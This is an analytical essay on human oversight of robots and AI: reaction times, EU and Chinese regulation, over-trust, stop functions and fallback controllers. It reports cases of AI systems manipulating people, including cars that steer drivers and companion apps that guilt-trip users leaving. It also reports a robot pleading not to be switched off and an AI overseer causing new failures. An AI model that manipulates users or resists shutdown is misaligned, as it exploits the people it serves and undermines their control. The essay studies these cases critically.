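A person can approve a robot's decisions in advance only when those decisions can wait. The π0.7 system switches to a new chunk of movement two or three times a second, which is too fast for anyone to approve. A person could instead approve the steps that its planning network writes, such as "open the fridge door". If cleaning a kitchen takes 40 of these steps and each approval takes five seconds, the robot spends only about three minutes waiting, but its owner has to stay nearby the whole time and may lose much of the benefit of having a robot do the cleaning. Approving a step also doesn't control how fast the arm moves or ensure that nobody is standing behind the fridge door.

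A supervisor who watches a robot and stops it by hand can be too slow to prevent a collision. Suppose a warehouse robot drives at 1.5 m/s and its supervisor needs 2 s to see a problem, understand it and press the stop button. The robot travels 3 m before its brakes engage. If it then slows by 1.5 m/s every second, it stops after another 0.75 m, or 3.75 m in total. If a worker steps out from behind a shelf 2 m ahead, the robot hits them after 1.3 s, while the supervisor is still reacting. With the same braking, an automatic stop that reacts in 0.1 s halts the robot within 0.9 m.

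The 2 s figure also applies only if the supervisor is already watching the right robot. If she is responsible for 20 robots, and each needs one minute of help in every 40, she is busy about half the time. Nearly half of the calls for help will then reach her while she is dealing with another robot. She can still help with slower problems, such as a robot that has parked in front of a fire exit or is heading for the wrong ward.

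A person who sets limits beforehand does not have to react to anything. She decides how fast the robot may go, where it may travel and what it may pick up, and the robot's safety system enforces those limits. Factory separation distances work this way, since they are based on a walking speed of 1.6 m/s that someone chose long before the shift began. But the person setting the limits has to foresee what could go wrong, and reviewing the records afterwards is too late to protect the first person hurt.

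### What European law asks of the supervisor

The AI Act's rule on oversight appears, as amended up to July 2026, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page. Once the rule applies, a provider must design a high-risk AI system so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use, with measures that match its risks, its autonomy and its setting. Some of these measures belong in the product, and the provider can leave others to the business that uses it. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge must be able to:

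- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies
- remain aware of "automation bias", the tendency to rely too much on its output
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt "in a safe state"

Article 14 doesn't specify how quickly a supervisor must be able to intervene, or how often she must catch a fault. It is more specific about systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other biometric features, where two competent people must usually confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. A robot about to turn a corner has no time to wait for two people to confirm its prediction, and often no time to wait for one. The article's wording is open enough that *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements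 in AI Regulation?* (2025) treats checking compliance as a research problem.

The Digital Omnibus moved machinery to Section B, so robots whose AI is high-risk because of its safety role will get equivalent duties through the Machinery Regulation by August 2028. In *AI Omnibus deal*, the digital rights group EDRi opposed this change because it pushes AI in machinery away from the AI Act's general rules.

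The Machinery Regulation already contains a more concrete rule, applicable from January 2027, for mobile robots that work without an operator's permanent involvement. Where relevant, these robots must have a "supervisory function", defined as remote, non-permanent surveillance through a device that receives information and gives limited orders. The supervisor can use it only to stop the robot, start it, or move it to a safe position and a safe state. The supervisor must be able to see the robot's movement and working area, directly or on a screen, and the protective devices must be working. The robot must alert the supervisor to dangerous or unforeseen situations that need intervention, and it must not be able to operate while the supervisory function is inactive.

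The last condition is hard to apply. If surveillance need not be permanent, the supervisor can presumably look away, so "inactive" probably refers to the link and the device rather than to her attention. The text doesn't specify whether a robot may keep working while she is on a break.

More importantly, the robot's control system must perform the safety functions itself, even when a supervisor gives the orders. The robot must also work in a protected enclosure or detect nearby people and obstacles, or both if the risk assessment requires it. A maker therefore cannot replace the person detector with a supervisor watching a screen. Under a separate ergonomics rule, designers must avoid monitoring tasks that require long periods of concentration. Together, these provisions leave emergencies that last a second or two to the machine and slower problems to the person, which fits the arithmetic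 above and what psychologists know about attention.

### Attention and over-trust

The British psychologist Norman Mackworth studied the problem in the 1940s, because radar operators were missing signals. In *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (1948), he had people spend two hours watching a pointer move round a blank dial in small steps and pressing a key whenever it made a double step. They missed about one signal in six in the first half-hour and about one in four in the second, although the task had not become harder.

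A person monitoring an automated machine also has to work out what is going on before taking over. Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, put 26 drivers in a simulator and asked them to take back control from an automated car when there was no emergency. Even with no other task, the drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds. A robot moving at 1.5 m/s would cover about 3 m in the shortest time and 39 m in the longest. People react faster when they can see an emergency, so these times don't predict how quickly people would take over in a warehouse, but they show that a single figure of 2 s can conceal a wide range of times.

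Faults that give no warning are even harder for supervisors to handle. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), people oversaw software agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on a computer), and some of the agents' work contained a silent defect. Participants who missed a defect were often highly confident in the result, and seeing the previous round's outcome did not correct this. Those who found a defect tended to have spent longer on the task.

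An obvious failure seemed to make people more careful, but only briefly. Participants resolved 12 of 24 silent defects when the defective task came straight after an obvious failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The researchers call this only suggestive because it rests on 35 tasks. If it holds for robots, a supervisor will be most careful just after an accident and may become less careful after a few uneventful minutes.

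When people step in also depends on the signs they look for. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026), participants supervised a robot that was exploring an area by itself, and could take over when they thought it needed help. Novices waited for clear signs, such as the robot stopping or getting stuck near a wall, while an experienced operator described stepping in because it was navigating inefficiently. A novice would get no such clear sign from a robot that confidently took the wrong path towards somebody.

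People also follow robots that they have reason to doubt. *Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (Robinette, Li and colleagues, 2016) describes an experiment at Georgia Tech in which a robot led each participant to a meeting room. It guided half of them badly. The experimenters then filled the corridor with artificial smoke and set off the fire alarm, and the robot pointed the way out. All 26 participants followed it, although they could have left through the door they had entered. Some may have guessed that the fire was not real, which would make following the robot less reckless than it looks.

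A robot's manner can have a similar effect. *Cognitive Trust in HRI* (2025) varied how competent a robot was and how attentive it was to participants as they solved visual puzzles with its advice. The robot gave wrong advice on five puzzles, and the researchers counted how often participants gave the same wrong answer. The paper's subtitle, "Pay Attention to Me and I'll Trust You Even if You are Wrong", indicates that attentiveness made participants more likely to follow wrong advice. That is a problem for the Machinery Regulation's duty to make robots respond to people appropriately, since a robot that does this well may get less scrutiny than it needs.

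Most of the people studied were not supervising a physical robot at work, and there is little direct evidence on how long a person can effectively supervise a fleet of robots. But the findings agree that a supervisor is least likely to be ready when the robot has been working well for a long time, which will be most of the time if the robot is reliable.

### Stopping a robot that balances

A supervisor who reacts in time still needs a stop command that makes the situation safer. Aaron Prather, who chaired the IEEE study group on humanoids, explains in t3n's *Warum humanoide Roboter ihre eigenen Sicherheitsregeln brauchen* that cutting the power with the usual red button would probably make a humanoid fall over.

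The article describes Digit, a humanoid from Agility Robotics that moves boxes of up to 16 kg at the clothing company Spanx, where walls or laser barriers separate it from people. At a trade fair, a Digit that had been carrying boxes for some time suddenly collapsed face down on the concrete with its load. The article gives 1.80 m and 65 kg as the size of a machine that nobody would want to have fall on them. The top of a rigid pole of that height would hit the floor at about 7 m/s if it toppled over. A humanoid's knees and hips would probably fold and change the fall, but anyone closer to it than its own height would still be in danger.

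Electrical safety engineers distinguish three kinds of stop. In a category 0 stop, the machine loses power immediately. In category 1, it comes to a controlled stop and then loses power. In category 2, it comes to a controlled stop and keeps its power. Category 0 is usually enough for a fenced robot arm. A humanoid needs category 2 to stand still, or category 1 if it can first get into a position from which it cannot fall.

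Agility's proposal combines these. Digit could slow down gently when a person comes too close, put down whatever it is carrying, and get onto its hands and knees before switching off. Pras Velagapudi, the company's chief technology officer, says the robot needs time to reach a safe state. A slower stop requires more clear floor space around the robot. In the earlier example, the arm needed 0.4 s to stop, in which a person walks 0.64 m. If a humanoid needs 3 s to put down a box and kneel, the person walks 4.8 m. A maker could argue for a shorter distance because the robot is standing still for much of that time, but only if its balance is reliable enough to count as a safety function.

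The Machinery Regulation leaves room for a humanoid that kneels when stopped. An emergency stop must end the hazardous process as quickly as possible "without creating additional risks", and may trigger protective movements. A stop that leaves the power on is also lawful if the machine monitors and maintains the stopped condition. The provision on power failures is harder to meet, because an interrupted supply must not lead to a hazardous situation, and a humanoid with a dead battery can't kneel. The maker could add a reserve battery for kneeling, or keep people farther away than the robot is tall. Brakes that lock the joints would stop the robot from crumpling, but it would still topple if it lost power in mid-stride.

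Federico Vicentini of Boston Dynamics leads the group drafting ISO 25785-1. He wants to standardise the goal and let designers decide how to reach it. That seems right while designs differ so much. But an assessor will have to judge each maker's safe state separately, and a bystander won't know whether a robot is about to freeze, kneel or walk away.

### A simple controller that takes over

Where a human supervisor would react too slowly, engineers can add a second controller that takes over automatically. Lui Sha described a widely used version of this design in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001). A complex controller, which may be a neural network that nobody can fully verify, normally runs the machine. A simple controller does little except keep the machine safe, and engineers can check it thoroughly. A monitor compares the machine's state with a limit and switches to the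 simple controller before the machine crosses that limit.

The hard part is choosing the moment. The monitor has to act while the simple controller can still succeed, so it needs to know how much room that controller requires. Suppose the warehouse robot is driving at 1.5 m/s towards the edge of a loading dock. The monitor checks its position every 0.05 s, the brakes take 0.1 s to respond, and braking takes 0.75 m:

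1.5 m/s × (0.05 s + 0.1 s) + 0.75 m = 0.98 m

If the robot gets within 0.98 m of the edge at that speed, the monitor must apply the brakes, regardless of the neural network's plan. The stop is unnecessary if the network was about to turn the robot away, but the monitor does not have to check for that to keep the robot safe.

The US Air Force began fitting F-16 fighters with automatic ground collision avoidance in 2014. The system calculates the last moment at which a standard recovery manoeuvre would clear the ground. If the pilot has not reacted by then, it rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up. This simple controller can override the pilot because a pilot who has blacked out cannot supervise the aircraft.

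Unlike the edge of a dock, people move, so a monitor that protects them has to assume something about how fast they will approach. It also needs sensors that detect people, and sharing a camera with the neural network is dangerous here too. In a humanoid, the simple controller must also keep the robot on its feet. Catching a stumble while the robot is holding 16 kg is harder to verify than braking two wheels, so this controller may be nearly as complicated as the one it replaces.

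Some researchers have tried using another AI model as the supervisor. In *Body and Soul* (2026), a model called Astra monitored a robot-control network called Xiaomi and could correct it or take over. With Astra supervising, the robot completed 37 of the 85 scenes in which the control network had failed alone. It completed 5 of the 9 scenes where the network had done things in the wrong order, but 6 of the 20 where the network had gone for the wrong object.

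But the robot also failed 11 tasks that the network had completed alone, and Astra had intervened in every one. In three of these, a corrective grasp missed and the takeover software then kept the gripper closed, so the robot could not try again. In another episode, Astra apparently mistook normal work for a stall and told the robot to fetch a spatula that it was already using to stir corn. Part of the improvement may be luck, since 22 of the 37 rescues were on tasks that the network could sometimes complete alone. The overall gain is still worthwhile for household chores. For safety, though, an overseer that can introduce new failures needs a simple external limit as much as the robot does.

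### The remote operator in the living room

Some makers use teleoperation, in which a person controls the robot from a distance, to do what the software cannot do yet. A lawyer's commentary on Mondaq says that NEO, a home humanoid from 1X Technologies, works autonomously roughly 60–70% of the time, and that a person in California with a virtual-reality headset controls it the rest of the time. The commentary does not trace this figure to the company or say whether it refers to hours or tasks. If it refers to hours, a person would control the robot for about one of every three hours it works.

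That person can see into the home. An owner who pays $20,000, or $499 a month, can at least agree to this in advance if the maker explains it clearly. The commentary's author thinks failure to warn may be the easiest claim for an injured American customer to bring. Guests, children and cleaners usually have not agreed. About 20 American states have their own privacy laws, but none was written for a machine that films and maps a house as it moves around. In Europe, a company whose staff watch identifiable people through a robot's cameras is processing personal data, and must meet further conditions if the staff are outside the EU.

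Manufacturers can make remote operation less intrusive. The robot can ask permission before each session, show a light while someone is connected, blur faces before images leave the house, and stay out of bedrooms and bathrooms while someone is operating it remotely. Blurring makes the robot less safe, though, if it hides which way a child is looking.

Responsibility is easier to assign while the operator is controlling the robot than at the moment of handover. An operator who knocks over a kettle has made a mistake at work, and in most legal systems the employer is responsible for it. If the operator lifts the kettle and returns control to the software, and the robot drops it a second later, a company that supplies both the operator and the software may be responsible either way. But a contractor who employs the operator will want to know whether the operator or the software had control.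 The owner's instruction may also have contributed.

Where the Machinery Regulation covers the robot, it counts a person who guides a mobile machine by remote control as its driver. A remote-controlled machine must stop automatically if the driver loses control or if an expected signal does not arrive in time. For a humanoid on a home internet connection, this raises the problem of the safe state again, because the robot has to finish by itself whatever it was doing when the connection dropped. It therefore needs some reliable autonomy even while a person is driving it.

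As the software improves, each operator will probably look after more robots. She would go from driving one robot with her full attention to overseeing many and stepping in only when something has gone wrong. That improves privacy, since nobody sees the uneventful hours, but people are much worse at this job than at driving.

### A right to human intervention

European data protection law also gives individuals a kind of override. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the organisation must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their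 point of view and contest the decision.

The drafters had decisions like the refusal of a loan in mind. An applicant can ask the bank to have an employee look at the file, and the employee can reverse the refusal a week later. A robot that predicts that a worker will turn left, and therefore passes on her right, acts before she can ask anyone to review its decision, and if the prediction is wrong and the robot hits her, a later review can't undo the collision.

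It isn't clear that Article 22 covers such a movement. The robot would have to be processing personal data, and the movement would have to be a "decision" with a significant effect. A camera image of a recognisable worker is probably personal data, but an anonymous shape from a laser scanner may not be. The EU's Court of Justice read "decision" broadly in a 2023 case about credit scores from the German company SCHUFA, and a collision would certainly have a significant effect on the person hit.

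On a broad reading, however, a robot could not lawfully decide how to move around a passer-by unless a specific law authorised it, because she has no contract with its operator and has not explicitly consented. That would be a strange result, and a court would be more likely to treat the movement as a matter of product safety than to accept it.

Article 22 is more useful for decisions that last. A security robot might refuse somebody entry to a building, or software might use a warehouse robot's records to mark a worker as slow and cut her shifts. A person can review these decisions and change them. Review helps only if the decision can still be undone by the time a person looks at it, so for movements, people have to be protected by limits set beforehand.

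### Approval points for software agents

Designers of software agents face the same choice between having a person approve actions and having a person watch, though the person usually has more time to respond. The first version of a voluntary guide from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) dates from 22 January 2026, according to CMS's *Singapore Issues Global First Agentic AI Model Governance Framework at Davos*. The May 2026 version, *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), distinguishes four levels of human involvement, from a person who approves every action to one who only observes, with audits afterwards. IMDA acknowledges that continuous oversight of everything agents do becomes impractical at scale.

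IMDA recommends requiring human approval only at significant points. These include high-stakes actions such as editing sensitive data, irreversible actions such as making a payment, and unusual actions such as choosing a delivery route twice as long as the median. Users can add points of their own. A coding assistant from the Chinese company Tencent, for example, can read files freely but needs permission to change them, and it explains complicated commands in plain language before asking for approval.

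Companies already supervise many agents closely. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 86 deployed systems in which 68% ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened. It also cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy without help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76% reliability, one system needed people to review 39.2% of its work, and the other needed 29.6%. A buyer who compared only their accuracy would have missed that one needed about a third more human review.

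*Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, MDDI's launch notice, describes automation bias as the tendency to over-trust an automated system that has performed reliably in the past. IMDA suggests tracking how often people reject or change an agent's actions and how quickly they respond, because rare rejections and fast responses may mean that they are approving everything unread. Neither measure is conclusive, since people also rarely reject the work of an agent that makes few mistakes. An employer can test whether reviewers are checking the work by inserting a few known faults and counting how many they catch, as airports do when they add images of weapons to the X-rays of ordinary bags.

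Some of this applies to robots. A robot could ask before it uses a knife, leaves the building or picks up a child, because it can wait for an answer. The distinction between actions that only read and actions that change something is less helpful, since every movement changes something in the room and a dropped glass stays broken. IMDA also advises blocking an action if no supervisor is reachable. That is usually harmless for a software agent, but a robot that stops in a doorway during a fire, or halfway through lifting a patient, may do a lot of harm.

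### Human judgment over weapons

Armed forces have argued about the same three arrangements for longer than robot makers have, and with higher stakes. The US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, first issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023, requires that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a person to approve each shot. People can also exercise judgment by deciding where, when and against what kinds of target a weapon may operate. If the weapon cannot keep its engagements within a time and area that match the commander's intentions, it must stop or request further instructions.

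The directive normally requires senior officials to review an autonomous weapon before development and again before use. It exempts some systems that defend bases, ships and vehicles against incoming missiles under an operator's supervision, if they do not target people. Missiles arrive too fast for anybody to approve each interception, so the government has openly accepted that a person can only supervise these systems.

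Many states want firmer rules. The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 parties, held a review conference in Geneva that ended on 21 November 2026. Before the conference, seven countries including Brazil and Austria proposed negotiating rules to limit machines that kill without human control, as CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports. About 100 countries supported binding rules, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the approach. Decisions under the treaty require consensus, so a single objection could have blocked the proposal.

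The conference instead gave government experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding (News, *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation*, 2026). The International Committee of the Red Cross called this a missed opportunity. It wants to ban autonomous weapons that directly target people and those that are unpredictable, and to restrict the rest. The ban on unpredictable weapons would be harder to write, because the experts would have to decide how predictable a machine must be before a commander who sets its limits can be said to control what it does.

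## Rules against manipulation, deception and emotional dependence

Supervisors and stop buttons protect people from a robot's movements. They are less useful when a robot influences people, because the only person watching it may be the one it influences. A robot could, for example, talk its owner out of switching it off. The European Union and China have started to regulate this kind of influence directly.

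### Planning around a person's reaction

A forecaster usually treats a person's path as something the robot has to fit around. Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016), in *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions*, started from the fact that a driver's next move depends partly on what the car does. Their planner uses two scores. R_H describes what the human driver wants, such as keeping up speed and avoiding collisions. The researchers estimated it from recorded driving, by working backwards from people's choices to the goals that would explain them. R_A describes what the engineers want from the autonomous car. The planner then solves one problem inside another:

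u_H*(u_A) = the driver's actions that maximise R_H if the car does u_A

u_A* = the car's actions that maximise R_A if the driver responds with u_H*(u_A)

For each manoeuvre it considers, the car works out the driver's best response and scores the result. It carries out the first step of the best plan, then plans again. If the reward function R_A rewards a change in the driver's behaviour, the planner looks for a way to cause it. In simulation, the planner produced manoeuvres that nobody had programmed. The car merged in front of a driver to slow her down, blocked two lanes so that she moved to a third, and backed up slightly at an intersection so that she would go first.

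Sadigh and colleagues then tested the planner on people driving in a simulator. It shifted their driving in the intended direction, compared with a car that only avoided collisions. The study was small, and drivers may give way differently when a crash could hurt them, but it shows that the method works on people, not just on a model of them.

A later paper, *Maximizing Road Capacity Using Cars that Influence People* (2018), applies the same idea to traffic management. It acknowledges that optimising the car's reward can "implicitly manipulate" the human driver. Each car's planner models its influence on one driver and treats everyone else's actions as fixed, so it doesn't account for cars behind that driver having to brake.

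A car can also provoke a reaction to learn something. In the simulations of *Active Probing and Influencing Human Behaviors Via Autonomous Agents* (2023), a car tested the driver behind it to find out her preferred speed. A car that never did this assumed that she wanted to go only as fast as it was going. If her preferred speed was above a cutoff, such as 23 m/s, the probing car headed for the widest gap in the next lane and braked to block her, and she changed lanes. She may well have been better off there, but she did not know that the car had arranged it.

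### From helping to steering

Suppose a self-driving car wants to move into a lane where a driver is approaching from behind. It can wait, signal and merge slowly, or cut in so that she has to brake. The planner picks the manoeuvre with the lowest cost:

cost = car's delay + λ × driver's delay

The weight λ (lambda) sets how much the driver's time counts.

| Manoeuvre | Car's delay | Driver's delay | Cost if λ = 0 | Cost if λ = 1 | Cost if λ = 4 |
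|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait for a gap | 6 s | 0 s | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Signal and merge slowly | 3 s | 1 s | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| Cut in | 1 s | 4 s | 1 | 5 | 17 |

When λ, the weight on courtesy, is 0, the car cuts in. At 1 it signals, and at 4 it waits. Its model of the driver is equally accurate in all three cases. *Courteous Autonomous Cars* (2018) warns that planners that treat traffic as a game are making cars more aggressive, and proposes adding a courtesy term. This term also helped explain recordings of human drivers, who apparently give some weight to other people's convenience too.

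An authority could ask car makers to declare such a weight, just as it could ask for the assumed braking of the car in front. But a weight on delay does not cover honesty. A car that backs up at an intersection and then waits gives the other driver an accurate signal. If it backed up only to see how she would react and then drove off, it would mislead her, even if she lost no time. Blocking her is a separate problem, because it removes an option without distorting her judgement. For a robot that talks to its owner, it is also unclear what λ should multiply, since the owner's guilt, unlike a driver's delay, is not measured in seconds.

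### How readily people give in

Experiments on robots' social influence have mostly used scripted lines rather than a planner. In *Do a robot's social skills and its objection discourage interactants from switching the robot off?*, Horstmann, Bock and colleagues (2018) asked participants to switch off a small humanoid called Nao at the end of a session. Nao begged 43 participants not to. Thirteen of them left it on, and the others hesitated longer than people who had heard no plea.

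Children are easier to pressure than adults. In *Children conform, adults resist* (2018), Vollmer, Read and colleagues had people judge the lengths of lines while a group of robots sometimes gave the same wrong answer. Adults ignored the robots, but children aged seven to nine, who got 87% right alone, got 75% right with the robots. About three-quarters of the children's wrong answers matched the robots'.

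People object to some robot deceptions more than others. Rosero, Dula and colleagues (2024) described several to 498 participants in *Human perceptions of social robot deception behaviors*, and participants disapproved most of a housekeeping robot that was secretly filming. However, they read about the filming in a written story and might not have noticed it in their own homes.

The most relevant commercial evidence comes from chatbots, which can already run the conversation in a companion robot. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) collected 1,200 farewells from six popular companion apps. In more than a third, the app replied with a tactic such as making the user feel guilty or hinting that they were about to miss something. In controlled experiments, such replies increased engagement after the goodbye by up to 14 times. People stayed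 out of curiosity or anger rather than enjoyment. One of the six apps used no such tactics, so a companion app can operate without them.

A robot could add to this by standing in the doorway or reaching for its owner's hand. Researchers have published little on how much these actions add, and even less on robots that learn over months which approach works on a particular person.

### The European ban on manipulation

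Article 5 of the EU's AI Act has banned certain uses of AI since 2 February 2025. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 5 Prohibited AI Practices* reproduces the ban on manipulation, which applies only if all of the following are true:

1. The system uses subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones.
2. The aim or the effect is to distort somebody's behaviour materially, by appreciably impairing her ability to make an informed decision.
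3. She takes a decision that she would not otherwise have taken.
4. The decision causes significant harm to her, to someone else or to a group, or is reasonably likely to.

A second ban covers systems that exploit a vulnerability due to age, disability or a particular social or economic situation. The system must materially distort behaviour and cause, or be likely to cause, significant harm, but it need not use a deceptive technique. The European Commission published guidelines on both bans in February 2025. One of their examples is a toy that rewards children for increasingly risky challenges, such as climbing on furniture. *Prohibited practices*, from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, notes that the guidelines are not binding and that Article 5 needs a case-by-case assessment.

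Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* concludes that the ban on manipulation applies even without an intention to manipulate. This reading fits the phrase "the objective, or the effect", although the word "purposefully" might seem to exempt a maker whose robot learned to manipulate people by itself. It is also the only reading that would work for a neural network, because a network trained to increase subscriptions can learn to make people feel guilty without anyone at the company having thought of it.

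The harm condition excludes much more. If a household robot acts hurt until its owner buys a €50 upgrade, she has probably not suffered significant harm. If it does the same to 100,000 owners, the maker takes €5 million, and a regulator could argue that the owners as a group have suffered significant harm. Both bans clearly cover a robot that persuades a man with dementia to send his savings to its maker. It is less clear whether they cover a robot that gradually makes a healthy adult prefer its company to that of his friends. The harm may be serious, but it builds up over years, no single decision causes it, and loneliness is not a listed vulnerability unless it counts as a "social situation".

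The ban probably wouldn't cover the lane-changing car either. The driver can see the car slow down and decides for herself to move over, so the car has hardly impaired her ability to make an informed decision. The ban fits a machine that deceives someone into a bad purchase better than one that exploits people's ordinary reactions.

### Reading emotions at work and at home

Information about a person's mood helps a robot influence them. Article 5 also bans AI that infers people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban applies even without proof of harm. The Commission's original 2021 proposal did not include it, according to Wolters Kluwer's *The Prohibition of AI Emotion Recognition Technologies in the Workplace*.

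The EU AI Act's ban on emotion recognition in workplaces and schools covers inferences from biometric data, such as facial expressions and voice patterns. HRD's *EU's new AI Act restricts emotion recognition systems in workplaces* reports that the ban extends to recruitment and probation. A warehouse robot therefore may not scan workers' faces for boredom, and a teaching robot may not watch pupils for frustration in order to adjust the lesson. A robot that slows down because a worker looks frightened probably qualifies for the safety exception. The ban does not cover detecting tiredness, because the Act treats fatigue and pain as physical states rather than emotions.

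The Machinery Regulation will require some robots to respond to people appropriately, which is harder if they are not allowed to infer how people feel. A robot can still respond to a raised hand or a shout, but it must not infer from these that the worker is angry unless safety or medical need justifies the inference.

The definition also raises a problem for behaviour prediction. As Lewis Silkin (2025) explains, the Act counts a system as emotion recognition if it infers "emotions or intentions" from biometric data. A forecaster that uses a worker's gait and gaze to predict where she is heading infers an intention. The workplace ban mentions only emotions, so it probably does not cover the forecaster. However, the Act also lists emotion recognition as a high-risk use, and that listing, read literally, could cover a robot's route-planning software. Legislators can hardly have intended this,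 and it would help if the Commission said so.

The ban on emotion recognition depends on the place, and a private home is not normally a workplace or a school. A companion robot there may read its owner's face every morning, detect that she is low and choose its words accordingly. The Act does not forbid this, though its high-risk duties will apply. The manipulation ban applies only if the robot uses her mood in a way that meets all four conditions. If she employs a carer, however, her home is also the carer's workplace, and the robot should not read the carer's face in this way.

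The argument for limiting the rule to workplaces is that an employee cannot easily refuse her employer's cameras, whereas an owner chose the robot. This argument is weaker for a parent who moved in with her son and his robot, or for someone who bought the robot before she developed dementia.

### China's three measures

China has gone further into the home, beginning with software. On 10 April 2026 five government bodies published interim measures on AI services that imitate a human personality and offer continuing emotional interaction, and the measures took effect on 15 July. They ban inducing emotional dependence, as well as emotional manipulation that leads users to unreasonable decisions against their own interests. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) sets out more specific duties:

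- A provider must remind users who show signs of excessive dependence that they are talking to an AI, and must display the time spent after every two hours of continuous use.
- It must end the session promptly when a user asks to leave, and may not hold her there with more conversation.
- It may not offer minors a virtual partner or family member.
- It must submit a safety assessment before launch, and again when it reaches a million registered users or 100,000 active ones a month.

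These rules govern services rather than machines, but they cover any format. Chinese legal experts cited in VietnamPlus' *Trung Quốc siết quản lý dịch vụ tương tác AI* expect robots with emotional functions to follow similar principles. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have since removed intimate role-play from some chatbots, according to Eastern Eye's *No romance without consent* (2026).

Work assistants and question-answering services are exempt if they involve no continuing emotional interaction. 张 (2026), in *从“功能漂移”到“成本倒逼*, thinks this boundary will be hard to maintain because users turn general assistants into confidants. 张 cites a review of news reports on mental-health crises linked to chatbots, in which ChatGPT was named most often. News reports are a poor sample, and ChatGPT may be named most often because it has so many users. Still, the point applies to robots too, since an owner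 can come to talk every evening to a robot sold for cleaning.

On 30 November, the science ministry issued the second measure, ethical guidelines for research and development of "intelligent robots", humanoid or not. Developers of companion robots must assess the risks that users will become attached or find it hard to leave, and must give users a way to end the relationship. Global Times' *China issues ethical guidelines for intelligent robot R&D to promote responsible innovation* reports that developers may not optimise robots for longer use or stronger attachment. IT之家's *我国发布伦理指引规范智能机器人研发，明确以人为本等 5 项基本原则* adds that they must assess the risks again after a major technical update, which would cover a robot that starts encouraging attachment only after its software changes.

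Two days later, on 2 December, the industry ministry proposed a mandatory national standard on the ethical design of humanoids. Global Times (2026) lists its main requirements. The robot would have to identify itself as a robot for as long as it is on, obtain explicit confirmation before intimate physical contact, and let the user turn off its emotional mode with one touch. It could not encourage emotional dependence. It would also have to carry a unique, tamper-proof identifier, which would help investigators after an accident.

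None of this is in force. IT之家's *我国拟制定标准规范人形机器人伦理设计要求* reports that the ministry asked for comments between 3 and 9 December on a plan to write the standard. The drafters have 18 months, according to ABC Color's *China prepara límites al "acompañamiento emocional excesivo" de robots humanoides* (2026), so a finished text is unlikely before the middle of 2028, and its requirements may change.

Those drafters include the robot makers UBTech, Unitree and AgiBot, alongside public bodies and universities, according to ABC Color. Makers know what is technically possible, and they take part in writing most safety standards. But UBTech has an obvious interest in what counts as "excessive" companionship, because in June 2026 it launched a line of lifelike companions that can recognise and reproduce more than 20 emotional expressions and states, with premium versions at about $137,000. The universities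 and public bodies will need to press for a definition strict enough that a product already on sale could fail to meet it.

### Telling dependence from liking

Most of the proposed standard would be easy to inspect:

| Proposed requirement | What an inspector could do |
|---|---|
| Identifies itself as a robot while on | Leave it running for a day and watch |
| Emotional mode stops at one touch | Hold the same scripted conversation with the mode on and off |
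| Confirmation before intimate contact | Give unclear answers, or say yes and then no |
| Tamper-proof identifier | Try to change it |
| No encouragement of dependence | No agreed test |

Hours of use are not enough to determine whether an owner has become emotionally dependent on a robot. 张 remarks that someone who discusses philosophy at length with a chatbot may produce the same data as someone who has become dependent on it. Suppose that 2% of 10,000 owners are dependent, and that monitoring software flags 90% of them and 10% of everyone else. It would flag 180 dependent owners and 980 others, so about five in six alarms would be false. More accurate software would have to monitor private conversations more closely, which would further reduce owners' privacy.

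To tell whether an owner is dependent on her robot or simply enjoys it, a clinician would look for the signs used to identify other dependencies. The clinician would ask whether she tries to cut down and fails, whether she has stopped seeing people she used to see, and whether she misses the robot for an evening or stops eating properly when it goes away for repair. These questions are reasonable, but answering them takes weeks and requires her cooperation.

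Even in careful studies, it is hard to tell whether heavy chatbot use causes loneliness and dependence or results from them. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) followed 981 people for four weeks and measured dependence with questionnaires. Those who used the chatbot more each day were lonelier and more dependent at the end. However, participants chose how much to use it, so loneliness may have led them to use it more.

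### Testing the robot instead of its owner

An inspector is more likely to find a breach by examining the robot and its maker. The science ministry's guidelines support this approach because they address the optimisation objective, which a company writes down. If the training reward includes minutes of conversation, the breach is clear. But a careful company would remove that term and train on customer ratings or subscription renewals, which can also rise as users become attached to the robot.

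Optimisation can also happen outside the training code. Suppose a maker sends each of two versions of its software to 10,000 owners. The second version sounds hurt when its owner leaves the room, and daily use rises from 60 minutes to 66. If the maker then releases that version to everyone because of the extra use, it has optimised for attachment, even if no reward function includes it. An inspector should therefore ask for the records of such trials and the reasons for each release. Neither is in the contents the ministry has announced for the proposed standard.

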